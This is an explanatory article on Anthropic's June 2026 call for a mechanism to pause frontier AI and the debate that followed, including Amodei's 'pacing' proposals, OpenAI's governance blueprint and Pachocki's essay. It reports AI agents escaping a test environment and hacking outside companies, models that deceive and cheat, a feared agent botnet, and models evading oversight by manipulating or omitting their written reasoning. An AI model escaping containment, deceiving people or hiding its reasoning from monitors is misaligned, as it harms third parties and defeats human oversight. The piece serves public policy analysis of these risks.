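# Anthropic's June 2026 call for a way to pause frontier AI

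## What Anthropic published on 4 June 2026

Anthropic published the essay *When AI builds itself* on its website on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed what happens when AI does more and more of the work of making AI. They reported that Anthropic's own AI was already speeding up the company's research, and warned that the trend could end in AI systems that design their successors with no people driving the process. They wanted the world to have a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, and thought that one company stopping alone would achieve much less than several stopping together.

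Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, was about five years old at the time. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, and its main rivals are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and xAI.

The essay came out of the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house group for studying how AI affects society. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates the Institute's launch to 11 March, less than three months before the essay. Anthropic built it from three existing teams, one that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks its economic effects. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, it began with around 30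 people. Anthropic keeps the group inside the company so that its staff can see data that only the builders of advanced AI hold. However, outsiders cannot check much of what the Institute publishes, and its researchers work for the company they are reporting on.

On 7 May the Institute set out its research agenda. In it, Anthropic (2026) promised more detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its own work. It also asked how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI improvement, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions under pressure. The company expected the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose job is to hold Anthropic to the long-term good of humanity. The June essay provided the promised data four weeks later.

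Clark co-founded Anthropic and heads the Institute. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Clark's earlier jobs as technology journalist and policy director of OpenAI. Favaro is less well known, and reporters were unsure of Favaro's job title. Isidore (2026), in the CNN wire story *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, called Favaro the Institute's leader, though Anthropic had given that post to Clark in March.

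The essay can fairly be read as Anthropic's stated position. The employees quoted in it give their own views, not official positions, according to a note at the end. Elsewhere "we" means Anthropic, including in the passage on what the company expects it would do if others paused. The essay is not a scientific paper or a binding policy, and no mechanism holds the company to it.

### The ideas it depends on

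A model such as Claude gets its abilities mostly from training, not from rules that programmers write by hand. Training is a long computation that processes very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs better. Developers need computing power, or "compute", both to train a model and to run it afterwards, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. "Frontier AI" covers those models and the work of building the next ones, which is the part a pause would stop.

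Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Because these aims come out of training, developers have to shape them indirectly and then test whether they succeeded. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. When the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper raised science fiction with Clark, Clark instead described the managerial problem of staying in charge of fleets of AI scientists far larger and faster than any previous research staff.

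The essay centres on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people driving the steps. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. Automated AI research is a weaker concept that is easily confused with it, in which AI systems do the engineering and experiments that produce better AI, whether or not people direct them. Anthropic reports a great deal of automated research but no recursive self-improvement. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, but people still choose which problems are worth working on. Favaro and Clark say that gap in judgement is what separates today's AI from a system that could design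 its own successor.

### How the essay proceeds

It opens with a timeline of work at Anthropic, from people typing code on laptops in 2021 to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that hand hours of work to other agents. The last entry, in which Claude continuously improves Claude, is dated "20XX?".

Favaro and Clark then turn to public evidence. They cite a finding by METR, an independent evaluation group, that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. They also cite two standard tests on which models went from poor scores to nearly perfect ones. In one, models fix real software bugs, and in the other, they reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Favaro and Clark concede that tests like these cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so they turn to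 Anthropic's own records: code output, a staff survey, success rates on tasks of different difficulty, and trials in which Claude ran experiments or proposed the next step in a research project.

A short passage headed "What if we're wrong?" addresses the objection that the most important part of research is choosing what to work on, and that Claude does not do this well. Anthropic replies that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, Anthropic thinks automating the rest would still make progress compound.

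They then describe three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because returns diminish or because chips and electricity run short. They consider this unlikely and include it for completeness. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. They think the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI systems build their own successors at a pace set by the supply of compute, and people are mainly left with oversight.

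Loss of control, the gravest part of the warning, is mainly a risk in that last future, which the authors call plausible; they call a different one likely. The rare misbehaviour of today's models could grow with each generation and be less and less understood, until nobody can control it. It could also go well, because the models might solve alignment problems that people haven't been able to solve, or have the sense to stop. The authors say this is one of the things they are least certain about.

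### What it asks for, and what the headlines said

The closing section, "What should we do?", contains the request that made the news. Anthropic wants the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that institutions and alignment research can catch up. It commits to researching the systems a credible pause would need, above all ways for developers to check that the others have stopped, and to bringing together policymakers, researchers, civil society and rival companies. It says it expects to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same.

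Favaro and Clark do not ask anyone to stop now. They write of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and call it "not inevitable". They warn that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, but give no date. Their only dated forecasts are about the length of tasks AI can do. In 2026, AI might become able to do work that takes a skilled person days, and in 2027, work that takes weeks.

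Some headlines overstated Anthropic's call. The Straits Times ran AFP's report as *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), and CNN's wire story also had "global freeze" in its headline. "Global pause" appeared in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) and in Fortune's headline for Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. The articles themselves were mostly more accurate. AFP quoted the sentence about the option to pause, and Nolan stated the condition that several companies in several countries stop together.

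The confusion is understandable, because Favaro and Clark do write that slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively. But wanting a way to slow down is different from asking developers to slow down now. Clark made this point on CNN by comparing AI to a car without brakes, saying "all I have is a gas pedal", as Isidore reported. Some outlets got the distinction right on the day or soon after. Quartz (2026) described a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together, and the subheading of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described AI companies as preparing for a coordinated slowdown.

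Other reporting errors matter more because they change the warning itself. AFP, in the version carried by The Straits Times, reported that the latest models were beginning to show signs they could escape human control. The closest statement in the essay is that the rare misalignment in today's models might compound later. AFP also reported that Anthropic was looking to the United States and China in particular. The essay names no country, and Goldstein criticizes this omission in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

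Anthropic's report does not contain a two-year forecast, although two accounts attribute one to it. Goldstein says it warns of a breakthrough "perhaps two years away", and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives "within two years" as the report's own forecast. SiliconANGLE came closer by crediting the figure to Clark personally. The source is probably an interview Clark gave in May. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* records him putting the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. That personal estimate leaves considerable doubt, and its end date is two and a half years after the June essay.

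Two quotations in the press do not match the essay on Anthropic's site. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes Clark as writing that AI could build its successors "in the near future", but the wording on the site is "in the future". SiliconANGLE's article ends with a quoted sentence about "existential-to-the-species" stakes that does not appear on the site. Anthropic may have revised the page, or the reporters may have had other material from the authors. The essay itself is the better source for quotations about timing.

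### The sequence of events in 2026

The June essay sits in the middle of a crowded year, and Anthropic's position moved during it.

- February: Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safety measures its models require, a promise not to train a model without guaranteeing adequate safeguards in advance, as Nolan recounts.
- 11 March: Anthropic launched the Institute.
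- April: Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software, from public release, in the first of several episodes that Goldstein lists.
- 7 May: the Institute published its agenda.
- Shortly before 4 June: Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.
- 4 June: *When AI builds itself* appeared.
- The same week: President Trump signed an order giving the US government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, according to The Straits Times.
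- June: Amodei contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions, as Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put it with the help of Tolkien's talking trees.
- Later in June: the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, Goldstein reports.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, an incident that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.
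- 28 July: employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, with more than 1,200 signatures by the next day in the count of Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and 1,324 by early August in that of Willison (2026).
- Over the summer: OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several, which Anthropic revealed around the start of September, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.
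- 12 September, the date in Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*: Amodei called for an actual slowdown, to which the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.
- 30 November: Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

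The real change of position came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace". In June, Favaro and Clark had asked only for the ability to do so. The June headlines would have fit Amodei's essay better. As of early December, the pretraining delay was still in effect.

The argument over the June essay has five main positions. Anthropic wants a joint pause to be possible. OpenAI favors government rules and an international body. Some people want a stop now, without waiting for rivals to agree. Some critics see a business motive, either marketing ahead of a share sale or an attempt to burden competitors, and others think the warning is overstated. They disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI development, whether that acceleration would continue and weaken human control, whether anyone could verify a pause, whether it helps for one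 company to slow down alone, and whether rival companies and governments would ever join.

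## Anthropic's case for a joint pause

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should build the means for a joint slowdown before it needs one. Favaro and Clark don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models are improving quickly, and AI now does much of the work that improves them.
2. Governments, other institutions and alignment research move more slowly, so they are falling behind.
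3. Extra time would help them catch up.
4. A developer that stops alone buys very little time, because its rivals carry on.
5. Several developers will stop together only if each can check that the others have stopped.

Anthropic therefore argues that people should start working now on the terms of a pause and on ways to verify it, so that the option exists if they want it.

The conclusion is modest because people can accept it without believing that a pause is right today, or ever will be. In Clark's analogy of a car with a gas pedal and no brakes, the brakes would have to be installed before the driver reaches the first bend.

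Anthropic thinks that stopping alone would have little effect. In the fourth premise, Favaro and Clark add that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. They therefore argue against some slowdowns while supporting a joint one.

In June, Favaro and Clark gave the third premise the least support and did not explain what researchers would do with the extra months. Amodei addressed this in September, writing that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can act on their own, deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly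 reduce the risk.

Not everyone who wants a slowdown thinks a year or two is enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even if AI does some of the safety research (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). People on either side of this disagreement could accept the third premise. But if Lifland is right, the United States can't get the time it needs by slowing down only as much as its lead over China allows, and an international agreement becomes much harder to avoid.

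### Three futures

The value of the option to pause depends on how AI develops. Anthropic describes three futures and calls the first unlikely, the second likely and the third plausible.

The first is a stall, which could happen in two ways. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-curves, which start the same way and then flatten. Extra data and compute might never produce good research judgement, for example, and progress would then have to wait for a new idea to replace the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Or the limit might be physical, such as a sudden shock to the supply of chips or electricity. Anthropic doubts that either will happen because every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, which has not yet begun to flatten. This is fairly weak evidence, because an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential until it flattens. It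 also doesn't show whether the world can build enough power stations.

Even if AI progress stalled, things would still change. Favaro and Clark cite Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used the Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in important software. The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks, and patching them fast enough became the hard part.

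In the second future, where AI does most of the development work under human direction, a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 people or more. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future because Claude is much better at carrying out work than at choosing what to work on. The steps that nobody has sped up would still limit the overall pace, a constraint known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it and employees working with Claude come up with more ideas than the company can pursue. People would stay in charge, but they could misuse that control, for instance to surveil whole populations or tailor propaganda to each person. A pause in this future would mostly help governments and other institutions catch up.

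The ability to pause matters most in the third future, where AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark admit that it may be impossible to build tools that show whether the models are becoming safer or drifting out of control. If so, waiting for a clear warning before pausing would be a mistake, because the warning might never come. This is a good reason to have a pause mechanism early, but it also makes it hard to specify what should trigger a pause.

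Clark seems to take the third future more seriously than the official ranking implies. In May, Clark thought it would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2028, and told Axios that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen" across the industry. He used the term more loosely than Favaro and Clark had, to mean AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. His essay describes the second future arriving faster than he had expected, not the arrival of the third. By November he was calling recursive self-improvement a broad spectrum and reserving "full RSI" for AI that builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he said AI could not yet do.

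### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic wrote that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for checking on other developers existed and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The word "expect" makes this a forecast of the company's own behaviour. Anthropic uses "will" only for its planned research and meetings and for publishing the results. Those are the firm commitments, and they demand very little of the company compared with a pause.

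Under the wording "slow down or temporarily pause," Anthropic could choose anything from a mild slowdown to a full pause, and it does not say how long either would last.

The phrase about other developers "at or near the frontier" is even less specific. Favaro and Clark name no companies and do not say whether all of them must take part. If OpenAI and Google stopped and xAI did not, Anthropic could carry on without breaking its word. Favaro and Clark do say that a meaningful pause needs well-resourced labs in more than one country. The June essay does not name China, but in May Anthropic had described it as the only country besides the United States with such labs trying to build frontier AI, so the essay's conditions are hard to meet without Chinese companies.

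Favaro and Clark also say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of these. Until someone does, Anthropic has agreed to very little, though it would be unfair to expect one company to settle all three by itself.

Anthropic has offered to pause if its rivals do. If every leading company made the same promise, none would have to pause first, and quite possibly none would. The promise is still useful because Anthropic has told its rivals that it does not insist on winning. If they answered in kind, the companies would still need a way to check on each other, but that is easier to work on than a problem of motives. Rivals and journalists could also quote the promise back at Anthropic if its conditions were ever met. But embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking it, and Anthropic had already dropped a firmer safety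 promise in February.

That June, colleagues of Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, wrote a post titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. The title accurately describes what Anthropic wrote.

### What Amodei asked for six days later

On 10 June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a much longer programme covering regulation, jobs, medicine, civil liberties and foreign policy. It does not propose a joint pause. In a footnote, Amodei cites the Institute's essay for early data on recursive self-improvement but does not mention its call for a way to pause.

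Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Before this, Anthropic had mainly backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate.

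Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

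The plan would let regulators block a model's release but not order a training run to stop. The dangers in the June essay can arise before release, such as when a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. Amadori objected on these grounds, arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. Testing for automated research would at least give regulators some warning.

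Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and might then need harsher measures, but he did not want to act too early. The two June texts are therefore compatible, since Anthropic can support airline-style rules now and a way to pause later. But Amodei put the company's lobbying, including what he called substantial financial backing, behind proposals other than a way to pause.

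### Denying China chips while asking it to stop

Three weeks before the June essay, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry between the United States and China. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In the one Anthropic wanted, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, the two countries are about even, and the Chinese Communist Party helps set the rules for AI and uses the best models for automated repression.

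Anthropic's plan relied on America's lead in computing power. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American chipmaker Nvidia. According to the paper, Chinese labs stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and using "distillation attacks", in which they query American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic asked the US government to close these routes and promote exports of American AI, but did not recommend slowing AI development.

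Amodei's June programme similarly proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* attributed this to "Cold War logic". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarised the proposal more neutrally as a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies that would tighten chip controls and help secure democratic leadership in AI.

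China has little apparent reason to agree to a pause on these terms. Amodei wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Chinese leaders who believed this could hardly accept a pause that kept them in second place, especially one proposed by the side withholding chips from them.

The coalition would also be hard to join. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually do so, and would welcome countries that were not natural allies if they met its standards, which include giving up AI-powered repression. China's government would therefore have to change how it rules as well as limit what its companies train. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a complex technology, but that treaty required the United States and the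 Soviet Union only to destroy missiles, not to change their political systems.

Anthropic answers that a US lead comes first and helps the talks. In May, it supported talking to Chinese experts about AI safety and argued that the prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage, which would give it leverage over Beijing. A close race would hurt those prospects. Companies on both sides would rush out models without proper safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

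This argument has some merit. Chip controls would also make a pause less risky for the United States, since a country short of chips can do less AI development in secret while others pause. And if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, slowing American frontier development would slow Chinese progress too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this point to defend American limits that China has not agreed to. They argue that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

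A plan to widen the lead first and negotiate afterwards uses up years that Anthropic itself thinks may not be available. The company hoped to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but it noted in its June essay that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." The lead is also much shorter than the one Anthropic wants. Amodei said in November that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

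The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* starts from Amodei's premises but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that if the dangers are as large as he thinks, rules that bind only one alliance will not contain them. The Institute wants a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition and the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

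Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, plans to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". This rules out the obvious bargain of offering China chips in return for limits that others can check. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei gives two replies to people who ask about China. He says that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

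Those replies make sense for a slowdown among American companies that uses up part of the American lead. Denying China chips suits that kind of slowdown but fits badly with the pause in the June essay, which requires Chinese labs to stop under the same conditions as everyone else.

### From pausing to pacing

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, which he called "pacing". He defined it as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it. It did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build it, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked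 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

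In June, Anthropic treated a pause as meaningful only if several countries agreed to it. In September, international agreement was the last of three steps, and the first two could go ahead without it. Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A pause on equal terms with China could preserve that lead for as long as the pause lasted, but would not let it grow.

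On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation and, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported, asked Congress to make the whole industry slow down. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists five principles, and Lifland quotes most of them at length:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
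- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training and internal use as well as releases.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept the arrangement that Anthropic took on in September.
- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
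- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of ability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei wanted this law to set a minimum. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, states could go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The speed limit is the newest idea and the one aimed most directly at the third future. Companies can use each AI model to help develop the next one sooner, and a compulsory wait would add a fixed delay to every cycle. A wait of two or three months makes a modest difference if a cycle takes a year, but it takes up most of the time if cycles shrink to a few weeks. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide exactly which uses of AI in research count as recursive self-improvement, although they would still have to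 decide when a model is "significantly" more capable.

The effect may still be small. Lifland modelled a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 and generously assumed that it would apply to every incremental improvement. In the median result, the wait delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. He likes the idea and wants a longer wait.

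Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which it may extend. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended shows the commercial pressure on AI companies. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

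In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he continues to think stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". "Continues" suggests that his position had not changed since June. That is fair on slowing down, where he had if anything become bolder, because a government that can block a training run has something much closer to a brake than anything Anthropic had proposed to lawmakers in June.

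It is harder to defend on pausing. "Infeasible" fits the June essay well enough, since Favaro and Clark also thought the means of checking did not exist yet, but "undesirable" does not fit. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. A pause that everyone joined and everyone could check would address the first, because no state could use it to get ahead. The other two would still count against such a pause, yet Anthropic said in June that it expected to join one.

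Amodei may have meant something else, such as a long halt to all AI development, whereas the June essay was about a temporary pause at the frontier. It may also matter that he did not write the essay and is not among the 25 people it credits. But the "we" in the essay was Anthropic, and a rival deciding whether to take its promise seriously would now have to consider that the chief executive thinks pausing is a bad idea. The simplest reading is that Anthropic's position on slowing down has hardened and its interest in a pause has faded. Lifland also notices that Amodei now seems to think American measures could make the risk very small without much help from other countries.

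In the same passage, Amodei writes in brackets that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise goes further than anything Anthropic said in June because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, and the sentence includes no role for anyone outside the company in making that judgment.

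## OpenAI's case for government rules and an international body

OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not AI companies, should decide how fast AI advances. Its fullest account of this position is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for American law that it announced on 3 June, the day before Anthropic's essay appeared. In it, OpenAI says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The blueprint sets out what Congress should require of developers and does not propose a pause, while Anthropic's essay is mostly about what developers could agree to do together.

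### The June blueprint

The blueprint has three parts, starting with a federal safety law based partly on state laws. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, and Illinois was about to get one. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" because the states write the rules first and Congress then adopts them. The federal law would require companies to test their models for severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would also have to publish their safety rules, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The federal law would override (or "preempt") state laws on the same risks.

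The duty to report incidents applied only to models already in use, so it probably would not have covered the July hacks, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. In September, OpenAI called for requiring companies to warn the victims of such attacks, including those that happen during development and testing.

The second part concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The company would publish CAISI's findings along with its response. If CAISI missed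 a deadline set in law, the company could release the model anyway.

Because tests before release reveal little about how companies use their models internally, OpenAI also wants CAISI to work out how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies would share their own measurements, assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically, and CAISI would keep policymakers informed. The proposal would give officials no new power to slow that progress.

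The third part is a national resilience programme, meant to limit the damage from risks that testing doesn't catch. It includes investment in biological and cyber defences, a ban on federal agencies using frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation, and legal certainty for AI companies that want to work together on safety. It also includes tighter export controls on chips, and OpenAI called America's lead in computing power a "frontier safety strategy".

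### Objections to the blueprint

Khan (2026), who annotated the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, thinks the main danger is that state laws would lapse before the new rules worked. Congress could override state laws quickly, but the tests, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that the new rules need do not exist yet and would take years to develop.

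Khan also objects that OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although several of the duties depend on it. The evaluator cannot block a release, and companies can go ahead without it once its deadline passes, so Khan argues that it will have influence only if it has enough staff to keep up with every new frontier model. Khan adds that the government might assess the roughly five frontier companies faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

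Some of this is unfair to OpenAI, which wrote that compulsory testing should wait until CAISI was ready. It also wrote that Congress should override state laws with the federal framework "in place". But a law can be in place for years before the agency responsible for it can do the work, so the worry about a gap still holds. Khan is also right about definitions, because CAISI could hardly measure recursive self-improvement without choosing one, and OpenAI has used the term inconsistently. In June, the company defined it loosely, as AI speeding up AI development, and saw "early signs" of it. By September, it was writing that this kind of speed-up "is not recursive self-improvement".

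Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was much more favourable and called the blueprint a serious starting point, but he was wary of overriding the states. The state laws are already weak compromises. Congress could weaken them further or the government could fail to enforce them, and the states would no longer be able to step in.

Mowshowitz was less bothered by the missing power to block a release. He argued that if a test result were alarming enough, the White House and the security agencies would act whatever the law said, and the companies would cooperate. The government did act without a testing law that month, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) recounts. But improvised orders are a poor substitute for the public,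 accountable rules that OpenAI says it wants. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the blueprint because testing by a civilian office, mostly outside classified settings, would not turn into a licensing system.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, defended the company in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He argued that a patchwork of state laws confuses people and diverts money from safety, especially at small companies. He also argued that states lack the classified access and the experts to judge national security risks, and that the United States needs one standard at home before it can lead on one abroad. These are decent reasons to prefer one law to fifty, but they do not address the gap Khan described. OpenAI became more welcoming to state laws in September, when it endorsed four more California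 bills, some of which it had previously declined to back, and urged states to keep acting until Congress did.

### Why OpenAI wants both faster research and a way to slow it

Five days after the blueprint, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences can keep pace.

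The same plan lists building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff.

They want both because they see alignment as a hard research problem that people will not solve quickly enough without AI to test ideas and find mistakes. Pachocki (2026) supported this with two examples in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September. One is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was key to making the first AI assistants. The other is monitoring what models write as they reason, which became possible only after OpenAI had built models that reason in words. Both safety methods grew out of work on making AI more capable. If that pattern holds, stopping all capabilities work would also stop some safety work.

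Pachocki concedes a weakness in the argument, which is that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence. An automated researcher can work on either, and a company in a race has strong reasons to assign it to capabilities. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This competitive reason would apply even if AI were no help with alignment.

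Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence against dangerous AI built or misused by others. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called the reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That criticism goes slightly too far, since a company can sensibly want better models than the attackers have. But the more developers agree to slow down, the fewer new dangers there are to defend against, so Pachocki's argument is stronger against one company stopping alone than against developers stopping together.

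Pachocki did want a slowdown. The essay's main worry is that developers are losing their best way of checking on models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI tries not to reward or punish them for what they write there, so that training gives them no direct reason to hide bad intentions. Researchers can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. This is becoming less reliable, Pachocki wrote, for three reasons:

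- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

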